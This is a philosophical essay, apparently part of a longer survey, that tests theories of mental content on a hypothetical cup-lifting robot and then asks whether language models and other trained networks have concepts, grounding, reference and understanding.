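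Dretske argued in 1986 that the creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose the robot can also learn to activate C when it feels a cup or hears a spoon clink against one. There is then no fixed list of patterns that C has the function of indicating, but all the patterns are produced by cups. If the robot could only ever use this one pattern, C would have no definite content about the cup itself. Critics doubt that the ability to learn solves the problem, and they object that requiring it would deny definite content about external objects to perception that works from birth.

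The philosopher Karen Neander's answer requires no further learning. She argues that selection favours a response to the nearer cause because it is a means of responding to the more distant one, and not the other way round. In the robot's case, training preserved the response to light because it was a means of responding to vessels, so C is about something in the room.

But Neander's theory may not give C the content "cup". She developed it for perception, and it allows a state to represent only properties that can cause the perceptual system to respond. If being a cup depends on the maker's intention, a camera cannot respond to that property. C would then mean something like "cup-shaped thing", so the robot would be wrong about the bowls but right about a cup-shaped pen pot.

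### Do bowls depend on cups?

In 1984 Fodor still expected natural functions to explain how thoughts can misrepresent. By 1987 he had a theory that used neither functions nor history. He called it asymmetric dependence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its conditions. Applied to the robot, C means "cup" if:

1. It is a law that cups cause C.
2. Other things cause C only because cups do, while cups do not depend on those other things in the same way.
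3. This dependence holds at a given moment, and is not a matter of what happened first.

On Fodor's account, bowls activate C only because the robot mistakes them for cups. If cups stopped activating C, bowls would stop too, but cups would still activate C if better lighting stopped bowls from doing so. C means "cup" because its activation by bowls depends on its activation by cups, and not the other way round.

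The third condition makes the history of learning irrelevant. In Pavlov's experiments, dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivating is not a thought about food. Conversely, someone might learn to recognise dogs by looking only at foxes, and the resulting state should still mean "dog".

*Covariance II*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Cummins, questions whether the asymmetry exists. Shrews can make people think of mice because the two look alike. This would stop if shrews no longer looked like mice, or if that look no longer made people think of mice. In the second case, mice would not make people think of mice either. Similarly, if the pattern of light no longer activated C, neither bowls nor cups would activate it. Fodor therefore has to explain why only the first way of breaking the connection counts.

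The pattern of light is an even bigger difficulty. If the pattern stopped activating C, cups would stop activating it too. But if someone repainted every cup so that it no longer produced the pattern, cups would stop activating C and the pattern would still activate it. The link from cups to C therefore depends on the link from the pattern to C, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions C means "the pattern is here". A robot that recognised cups through many different patterns would avoid this result. But then there might be no single law on which all the others depended, in which case C would have no meaning.

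A programmer could also switch C on directly, whether or not cups activated it. The deeper problem, critics say, is that Fodor uses the dependence of bowls on cups to explain why C means "cup". It would be natural to explain the fact that bowls activate C only because cups do by saying that C already means "cup".

### Who uses the state?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan focuses more on how a system uses a state than on what causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes every representation as standing between a producer and one or more consumers, all shaped by selection or learning to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving wastes energy when there is no danger, but the response has survived because there often is. The slap therefore means that there is danger at that place and time.

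In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies a similar analysis to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true in the circumstances that make the response useful for survival. The first is true when a leopard is present, the second when an eagle is, and the third when a snake is.

In the robot, the visual system is the producer and the arm is the consumer. On Millikan's account, C's content is whatever had to be in front of the robot for its past lifts to succeed in the way that led training to preserve them. Those lifts succeeded because a cup was there. The pattern of light alone does not explain their success, since light cannot hold tea, and the bowls do not explain it either, since the robot could not lift them by a handle.

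This handles both the disjunction and distance problems. It also allows a state to be false most of the time, like the predator state Baker and colleagues discuss, as long as it was true often enough for its consumers to benefit.

Changing only the robot's arm could change what C means. Suppose the robot had learned to scoop vessels up from below, which worked equally well for cups and bowls. C could then mean "cup or bowl", even if the same things activated it as before.

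But the arm could use a small jug with a handle just as well as a cup, so C might mean "vessel that this arm can fill and lift". Philosophers have argued about a similar case in which a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Millikan says the frog's state means "frog food here", because food explains why snapping was useful. Neander says it means "something small, dark and moving", because that is what the frog's eyes can respond to. Others say it means "fly". If the frog snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander.

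Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that a theory that bases a state's content on its benefits can give answers that seem wrong. A mutation gives the kimu a state that they enjoy and that red things activate. They climb a hill every morning to see something red, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the state only because it leads the kimu away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means that there are no snorf about. Pietroski thinks it means "red", since the kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, a tortoise can recognise something as food although it cannot see that the thing is nutritious.

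Critics also say that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. The robot's lifts succeeded only when the cup had no hole and nobody knocked the arm, so C might mean "cup without a hole, and nobody about to knock the arm". Millikan replies that C can include such conditions only if its producer has the function of detecting them, which requires signals that carry information about them. The camera receives no signal that distinguishes a cup with a hidden hole from a sound one. This is a reasonable limit on her theory, but it makes content depend on input as well as use.

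### Functions from feedback

Nicholas Shea's theory also ties content to success, but it does not require a clear division between producer and consumer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three features that Shea expects of a system with representations.

| Shea's feature | What it means | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robust outcome | The system produces the same result from different inputs and in different conditions | It lifts cups in various positions and kitchens |
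| Stabilised outcome | Selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has helped to preserve the result | Feedback strengthened what led to successful lifts |
| Exploitable relation | An internal state has a relation to the world that helps produce the result | C correlates with cups |

When a plant closes its flowers only in response to temperature changes, the closing does not count as a robust outcome. If changes in light also cause it, the closing is just robust enough to count.

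C correlates with many things, including the pattern of light. For Shea, the correlation that matters is the one that most directly explains how the robot achieves its stabilised outcome. C correlates perfectly with the pattern, but the lifts succeed because C also correlates with cups. The correlation with cups explains this success even though it is imperfect, so C means "cup" and was wrong ten times.

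Some critics say that Shea's conditions count too many things as representations, because a plant's flowers are too simple to involve representation. The theory may also share Millikan's difficulty with contents that are too specific, since "vessel that this arm can fill and lift" explains the robot's success as well as "cup" does. More varied feedback could help. If the robot also had to put cups on one shelf and jugs on another, it would succeed only if C distinguished cups from jugs.

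For the three candidates in the first table, Millikan's and Shea's theories give the most convincing answer. They explain why C is about something in the room and why the bowls are mistakes, without relying on a teacher's intentions. They are less convincing on whether C means exactly "cup" or some other description of the things the robot can use.

### Other states and outside observers

According to conceptual-role theories, a state gets its content from its connections with other states. Wallis (2012) calls this view "functional role semantics" in *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Suppose C makes the robot expect something it can fill and lift, and suppresses the state it uses for bowls. These connections make more sense if C means "cup" than if it means "cup or dimly lit bowl" or "the pattern is here". Roles also help explain the content of thoughts such as "plus" and "not", since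 addition and negation are not objects that could cause anything.

One objection is that connections among states may fit more than one subject, as Haugeland's rules fitted both pegs and dominoes. A theorist can reply by including the camera and the arm in C's role. That ties C to the kitchen, but again leaves open which link in the causal chain C is about.

Another objection is that C's meaning would change too easily. If every connection counts, C gets a new meaning when the robot learns that cups can go in the dishwasher, and two people with different beliefs about cups never have exactly the same concept. A theorist could count only the connections that define what a cup is, but would then have to distinguish truths that hold by definition from ordinary facts about cups. According to Rey's (2018) short biography of Fodor, he rejected both such definitional truths and conceptual-role theories.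 A theorist could also settle for similar roles and similar meanings, but Lopes's argument about breakable cups needed CUP to have exactly the same meaning in both premises.

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and that there is no hidden fact about what C means. The robot's behaviour makes sense if we treat it as wanting to serve tea and believing there is a cup in front of it. We can even predict that it will try to lift a dimly lit bowl by a handle that is not there. Treating C as a belief about a pattern of light would not explain why the robot reaches across the table.

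Dennett describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and can't distinguish them from a Panamanian coin. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If someone then moves the machine to Panama because it can detect that coin, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett sees no further fact about what the machine's state "really" means.

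This view seems circular, because an interpreter already has thoughts about cups. Dennett replies that the patterns in behaviour that make an interpretation successful exist whether or not anyone notices them. Two interpretations, such as "cup" and "vessel that this arm can lift", may also work equally well. Dennett accepts this and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers such indeterminacy harmless in the case of the frog.

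### A robot with no past

A 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson raises an objection to theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. This "Swampman" walks, talks and fools Davidson's friends, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If content depends on selection or learning, he has no beliefs. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that teleosemantic theories are controversial because they imply that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

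Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and assembles an exact copy of the tea robot. The copy's state C responds to the same light and moves the arm in the same way, but no training has given that state a function. On a strictly historical theory, the copy would not be mistaken if it tried to lift a dimly lit bowl. A copy that engineers made on purpose would be mistaken, because Millikan allows a new item to get its function from the mechanism that produced it.

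Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman could be wrong. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but no such water was possible. Intentional states may likewise have a historical nature that intuition does not reveal. Papineau replies that his theory is about what intentional states are in the actual world, so an imaginary case does not refute it. Critics say that this reply gives up on explaining what intentional states are.

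The objection is stronger for people than for robots because of consciousness. Many philosophers think Swampman would have the same experiences as Davidson, since their brains are identical. If it seems to Swampman that something is red, he apparently has a state about something red. Defenders of historical theories must deny either that he has the experience or that it is about anything.

Others change the theory. Bence Nanay, for example, bases functions on what would help an organism survive and reproduce, so Swampman could have them at once. Shea still requires a history, but only a little. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but holds that Swampman can gain it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. The scrapyard robot could do the same after a number of successful and failed lifts. This makes the result easier to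 accept, although the robot's first attempt to lift a bowl still would not count as a mistake.

### When the training history matters

Suppose two robots have the same internal connections and now work in identical kitchens. The first learned from feedback on lifting cups, and the second learned in a factory from feedback on lifting cup-shaped moulds that nobody drinks from. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, their C states can differ in content, at least until new feedback in the kitchen gives the second robot's state a new function. On Fodor's theory, and on a pure conceptual-role theory, the states have the same content because the robots are now alike.

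The theories disagree in the same way about shortcuts. Suppose every cup in training stood on a tray, and C came to respond to trays. On Dretske's early theory, C would be about trays, because it responds to them. On a theory based on success, C could be about cups, because the lifts worked only when there was a cup on the tray. C would then falsely represent a cup in response to an empty tray, whereas on Dretske's theory it would correctly represent a tray.

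So on some theories, the examples and feedback used in training can help determine what C is about. On the others, they matter only because they produced the current system. Historical theories do not always require learning, since evolution can provide functions too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers doubt that natural selection could shape individual states for things such as cars and skyscrapers. Cups are similar, so the function of a state like C would have to come from learning or design.

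| Theory | Content assigned to C | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation | The pattern of light | Only produces C |
| Dretske's learning period | Cup; Fodor says "cup or dimly lit bowl" | Essential |
| Dretske's function to indicate | Cup, if the robot can learn new ways to detect cups; otherwise undecided between the cup and the pattern | Essential |
| Neander | Cup-shaped thing | Gives C its function; evolution could do so in other cases |
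| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Cup; critics say the pattern of light | Irrelevant to content |
| Millikan | Cup, or a vessel that suits the arm | Gives the arm and visual system their functions; evolution or design could do so in other cases |
| Shea | Cup, or a vessel that suits the task | Feedback stabilises the outcome; evolution or design could provide the function in other cases |
| Conceptual role | Cup, if C's connections fit cups better than anything else | Matters only by producing the connections |
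| Dennett | Cup, if that interpretation predicts the robot's behaviour best | Helps an interpreter, but fixes no hidden fact |

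## Do trained networks have contentful concepts, and do they understand?

Each time the tea robot tried to lift a vessel, it either succeeded or failed, and training strengthened whatever had led to success. Most trained networks never get this kind of feedback. An image classifier learns from labeled photographs, and a language model learns mainly by predicting text. Suppose the classifier has a state that becomes active when a picture shows a cup, and the language model has one that becomes active when a passage is about a cup. The theories of content disagree on what these states are about.

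| Theory | Classifier trained on labelled photographs | Model trained only to predict text |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation | A pattern of pixels | A pattern of words |
| Dretske's learning period | Cups, if only cups activated it in training | Talk of cups |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Cups; critics say the pixels | The word "cup" |
| Millikan, Shea | Cups, if matching labels counts as being right about cups | Cups, if predicting words does |
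| Conceptual role | Very little, as it has few connections | Cups, if its connections fit them |

People often write "cup" when no cup is nearby, so a text model's state cannot carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that a cup is present. Fodor's theory also implies that the state is not about cups, because the link from cups to the state depends on the link from the word, and not the reverse. If people had always used "cup" for bowls, the word would still activate the state, but cups would not. The answer is more open to dispute on Millikan's and Shea's theories, because it depends on what training rewards.

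### The vector grounding argument

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how these vectors could be about anything when the training data consist only of more text. "Grounding" can mean linking a word to sensory images, to other words, to a shared understanding in conversation or to entries in a database. All of these link one representation to another, so Coelho Mollo and Millière set them aside, along with Harnad's proposal. They look for a link to the world itself, which they call referential grounding, and argue for it in five steps:

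1. A state has content of its own if it carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the state has the function of carrying it. The function sets a standard of correctness, so the state can be wrong.
2. Text carries information about the world because its writers have had dealings with the world. A model's states can carry this information second-hand, much as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on what others have told them.
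3. Training strengthens the states that improve a model's output, so it can give them functions.
4. Some training improves the output by making it right about the world, and not merely more like ordinary text.
5. States that training kept for this reason have the function of carrying information about the world. They therefore have content, and so do the outputs they produce.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Coelho Mollo and Millière defend in two ways. The stronger defence relies on the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to favour the kind of answer people prefer. If people prefer accurate answers, this training favours states that track the facts.

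The other defence is that a model may predict text most efficiently by keeping track of the situation described, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. The best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its internal state that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the encoding of a square from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this second defence only to limited domains, because ordinary conversation has no rules as strict as those of a game.

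They also conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient. They see no clear standard of success in CLIP's training beyond matching photographs with captions. SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break instructions into steps a robot can carry out. But the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so connecting the model to a robot adds nothing to what its states are about. Newer systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA differ because their developers trained them on robot actions that achieve goals.

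The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that tuning models on people's preferences is a fairly minor procedure. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if tuning were what gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any.

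The conclusion they draw from their own thought experiment is harder to accept. Suppose one model learns to predict text and then goes through preference tuning, while another only learns to predict text but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. The two would give the same answers to every question, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second would lack whatever content the first owed to preference tuning. This follows from the historical theory of content in the first step, so anyone who finds it absurd is objecting to that theory.

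### Does training reward being right about cups?

Direct preference optimisation is a common form of preference tuning. Suppose judges see two answers to the question "Can I microwave a cup with a gold rim?" and prefer the accurate one, that the metal may spark. For each pair of answers, the loss is

loss = −ln [ rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ) ]

where *r* is how much tuning has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to *r*. Before tuning, *r* is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, *r* is 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

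This formula does not refer to cups or microwaves. If the judges had preferred the wrong answer, the same calculation would have made that answer more likely. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the judges choose the accurate answer 90 times and a plausible falsehood 10 times. A state that tracks the truth then fits the reward 90 times, while a state that tracks what the judges will approve fits it all 100 times. This is another case of the disjunction problem, with the judges' approval in place of the pattern of light.

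For the robot, Shea could answer by pointing to what explained its success. The lifts worked because a cup was there, whatever anyone believed. Here, the model succeeds when the judges approve, and the truth explains their approval only when they are right. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can have the function of tracking facts and still be wrong fairly often. This allows for the model's errors but not for errors in the standard used to train it. The problem doesn't arise when feedback is independent of anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a gripper holds a cup.

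The argument also treats similar cases differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states have content, since its training rewards only a match between pictures and captions. But preference tuning also rewards only a match, with the judges' choices. They could reply that the judges were asked which answer is true, whereas people write captions for all sorts of reasons. But then an ordinary cup classifier should qualify too if its labels come from people who were asked whether each photograph shows a cup, and it would have a better claim to content than CLIP does.

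The Othello result has a different limitation. The list of moves fully determines the board position, so the network could be tracking an abstract position rather than a physical board. Haugeland's solitaire player was in the same situation with pegs and dominoes. The result also doesn't establish why training produced the network's internal board. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish showing that a mechanism contributes to success now from showing that training kept it for that contribution. Changing a square on the internal board shows only the first. To show the second, researchers could train other copies of the network on records in which the board position does not help predict the next move, and see whether the same internal board still develops.

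### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression. These intents concern things outside language. Because text contains only the expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it would enable a learner to work out the intents.

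Their main illustration is a conversation by telegraph between two people on separate islands. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope, so Bender and Koller say it cannot comment usefully on a design for a coconut catapult, or help when the other person is being chased by a bear and has only some sticks. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear emergency.

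As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, later models give plausible answers to such questions, so this prediction has not held up well. A model that receives only text would still fail another of Bender and Koller's tests, in which the octopus is shown a row of objects and cannot pick out the coconut. They compare this test to training a model on Java programs without showing it what the programs do, and then asking it to run one. They admit that such tests are unfair, but say the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

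Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems that learn only from the form of language. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data in which people have marked how sentences are related. Many current models receive images, and chat models also learn from people's preferences, so the argument applies to their first stage of training and not to the finished systems. Researchers disagreed even about models trained only on text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that such a model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

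Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. They argue that a postage stamp need not look like the ones we picture, since it could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore lies mainly in its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and a text model can learn such relations. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and accept that models without senses lack other parts, such as what things look like.

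How well relations alone can determine what concepts refer to depends on how distinctive the relations are. Suppose a model has learned that red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a circle, in that order. Moving every name one place round leaves all the distances unchanged, so the distances do not determine which place is red. One example would settle where red is, and a second would settle whether yellow or blue comes next. Real colours are less symmetrical, which makes a unique match more likely. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that text-trained models recover much of the layout of human colour space, and that a few examples can align it with actual colours. They infer that the models already had the right relations, but a critic could say that the examples supplied the reference.

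Researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. Piantadosi and Hill count this as evidence that the vectors capture meaning. Bender and Koller had granted that highly accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their view, but suggested it might instead show that translation does not require understanding.

Conceptual-role theories also demand more than a good map of similarities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that they traditionally require a system to respond correctly to inferences and to combinations of concepts. A model that places "cup" near "mug" meets only part of this requirement, because it must also treat "the cup is empty" as a reason to deny that the cup contains tea.

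### Borrowing reference from other speakers

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that a language model's words can refer even if the model has had no contact with objects. In one example, a student named Luke reads a single false sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete, and repeats it in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this, so everything substantive that Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's message still says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

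On the view that Mandelkern and Linzen take from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still use the two words for different trees. Language models are trained on text whose words have such histories. If a model counts as part of the community, its word "cup" refers to cups, even if it could not tell a cup from a bowl.

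Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to the speech community. Membership may require a speaker to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as others do. Small children seem to meet this requirement and ants do not, but models are a harder case. Their argument is also about words, which can refer even if the thing that produced them does not. So even if a model's word "cup" refers to cups, it would not follow that a state inside the model is about cups. The word could refer because of how English speakers have used it for centuries, while the state behind the model's answer tracked only what judges approve.

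Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' sentences have no literal meaning because models lack the intentions it requires. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, settles which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could have had a different meaning and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply.

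"Cup" has the same ambiguity, since "the captain dropped the cup" could be about a trophy or a drinking vessel. But a language model's vector for a word changes with the words around it, so the model could be in one state when writing about trophies and another when writing about tea. Piantadosi and Hill regard this kind of internal state as a semantic intention, because it causes the words. Researchers can test whether the two states exist and whether replacing one with the other changes how the story continues, but these tests cannot show whether the states are intentions in the sense that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

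### Stand-ins and shared structure

The philosopher Florian Boge, whose work Freiesleben cites, suggests that networks develop something between full concepts and mere statistics. He calls these "functional concept proxies", parts of a network that sometimes give it abilities like those that concepts give people. A cup detector that helps a network name, count and find cups would be a proxy for the concept CUP, whether or not it is about cups. Boge uses the idea to explain why networks are useful in science. He adds that they may develop proxies for features that no scientist recognises, and so succeed for reasons nobody understands.

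The term "proxy" avoids overstatement, but it does not show that something is missing. If a concept is a lasting ability to sort things and use the sorting in further thought or action, a good enough proxy would be a concept. It would remain only a proxy if concepts need something more, such as original content or a place in conscious thought.

Landau and Keren criticise a different shortcut to content, which is to infer that networks represent the same reality if they organise things alike. Similarity scores compare patterns of activity but do not determine what the patterns are about. Two copies of the tea robot would match perfectly, but the match would not show whether their C states mean "cup", "cup or dimly lit bowl" or a pattern of light. Landau and Keren accept the more modest claim that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. To show more, they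 say, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states lead to success or failure in a task, and trace how the rest of the network uses them.

They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' finding of chance similarity between large networks shows that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. But the two problems are different. Correcting for chance can show that a similarity is real, but even a perfectly measured similarity doesn't determine what the networks' concepts are about.

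### Can the concepts recombine?

A state can have content without anything understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of cells in the visual cortex that represent edges but understand nothing about them. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1982 for a further requirement, that someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think that a cup is chipped and a chair is wet can also think that the chair is chipped.

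An ordinary classifier fails this test even if it has a good detector for every word involved, such as "cup", "bowl" and "chipped".

| Picture | Cup | Bowl | Chipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chipped cup beside a sound bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sound cup beside a chipped bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs are identical because nothing ties "chipped" to either object. Training on images with captions does not reliably fix this. Coelho Mollo and Millière say there is evidence that models such as CLIP learn much less about sentence structure than models that learn from text alone. So seeing cups may help a network to sort them but do little to help it combine what it has learned about them.

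Other networks do better. Millière describes an experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a series of small artificial languages, each with its own rules. In such a language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "dax fep" three red circles and "wif" a green circle, so "wif fep" should mean three green circles. After training, the network handled new combinations about as accurately as people and made similar mistakes, although nobody had built in a rule for combining words.

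Millière also reviews studies of how trained networks keep track of which property belongs to which thing. The networks have mechanisms for this, but the separation between a role and whatever fills it is a matter of degree. Defenders of an inner language with strict rules may say this falls short of Evans's requirement. Others reply that people are not perfectly systematic either, so networks should not have to meet a higher standard.

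A system that interprets individual symbols accurately can still fail to combine them. Quigley and Maynard tested a simple agent that moved around a grid in response to commands. It interpreted six single symbols, including WEST, accurately but failed on a held-out combination. The failure was in how it combined the symbols, because applying the intended rule to its own interpretations would have given the right answer.

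### Understanding as having a model

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a less demanding standard. A system understands a property of a thing if it contains a model that captures real regularities, is connected to the thing by stable "bridge principles", and supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance.

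In the grid of cups and bowls, for example, each shape can appear in 60 positions, so a system could memorise all 120 pictures and their names. The filter for tall shapes sorts all 120 using only four weights and a constant. The bridge principle is that an output of 1 corresponds to an object at least four pixels tall. By Freeborn's standard, the filter understands height in this toy world to a very small degree, but it does not understand what cups are for, because neither the pictures nor the task depended on that.

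Freeborn argues that deep networks often reach this kind of understanding, but that it tends to be fractured. A network whose units bend at zero divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a different weighted sum in each, much as flat tiles can approximate a curved surface. So it can be reliable in one region and fail in the next. Its internal variables may also differ from the natural ones, as when a network represents two mixtures of height and handle size instead of each one separately. This would help explain why a system can do some difficult tasks well and fail at easier ones.

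Freeborn does not extend the verdict to language models. He asks separately whether a model understands the language and whether this gives it an understanding of the world the language describes. A model could predict exactly how people talk about cups and still represent poorly what happens when someone drops one.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses a related test, under which a system knows a subject if a mechanism of fixed size gives correct outputs however many different inputs it receives. A single-digit multiplication table has 100 entries and has to grow to cover larger numbers, whereas a procedure for multiplication can stay the same size. Searle's rule book would have to contain such procedures for the room to answer any arithmetic question in Chinese. Choi concludes that manipulating symbols correctly is enough for meaning wherever someone can specify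 which outputs are correct.

This shows that the rule book cannot just be a list of answers, but not what the symbols are about, because a fixed procedure can be correct for more than one subject. For example, "First number ÷ second number greater than 1" works for both crockery and loan applications. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality and the nature of consciousness to be discussed separately.

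### Does aboutness require consciousness?

Some philosophers hold that only conscious beings have original intentionality. In the early 1990s Searle argued that a state is about something in its own right only if it is conscious or could become conscious. He reasoned that thoughts present things in a particular way, so someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although these are the same substance. He held that facts about the person's neurons and behaviour, leaving out conscious experience, could never settle which they wanted.

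The tea robot gives this argument some support. Neither Millikan's theory nor Shea's clearly settled whether C means "cup" or "vessel that this arm can fill and lift", and a person thinking about a cup does not seem to face that uncertainty. The objection that Swampman's experiences would be about things from the start also gives the argument some support.

The main argument on the other side comes from the science of vision, which explains sight partly by unconscious states that can be wrong. When people see the edges of a triangle that is not there, cells in the visual cortex respond as if the edges were real. Coelho Mollo and Millière count these responses as representations and treat consciousness as a separate matter. Searle's supporters can answer that such cells only behave *as if* they represented edges, but then they need another account of why describing the cells as right or wrong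 is so useful. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that understanding words does not depend on a conscious inner picture of the world.

Fluent conversation doesn't show whether a model is conscious either. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and described the movements as a story of pursuit, fear and escape. They suggest that coherent text creates a similar impression of a mind, and call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The impression could still be correct in a given case, but supporting it requires evidence about how the system works.

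### What experiments could settle

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that the question of grounding is ultimately empirical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, she thinks researchers should look inside models for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. This works once people agree on what that structure is. The table separates the questions a study could answer from those that would still depend on a theory of content or understanding.

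| Disagreement | What a study could find out | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Do a model's states track facts or approval? | Which of them the states follow after training by judges who make known mistakes | Whether the judges' mistakes set the standard |
| Is text enough for meaning? | Whether a text-trained model draws the same inferences about cups as people do | Whether meaning also needs reference |
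| Do a model's words refer? | Whether separate states control "cup" for trophies and for drinking vessels | Whether such states are intentions, and who belongs to a speech community |
| Do networks have concepts or stand-ins? | Which combinations they handle without practice | How freely concepts must combine |
| Does a network understand cups? | Whether it predicts what happens to cups in unfamiliar situations | Whether reliable prediction from a model is enough |
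| Is consciousness necessary? | Which unconscious states help to explain behaviour | Whether those states are really about anything |
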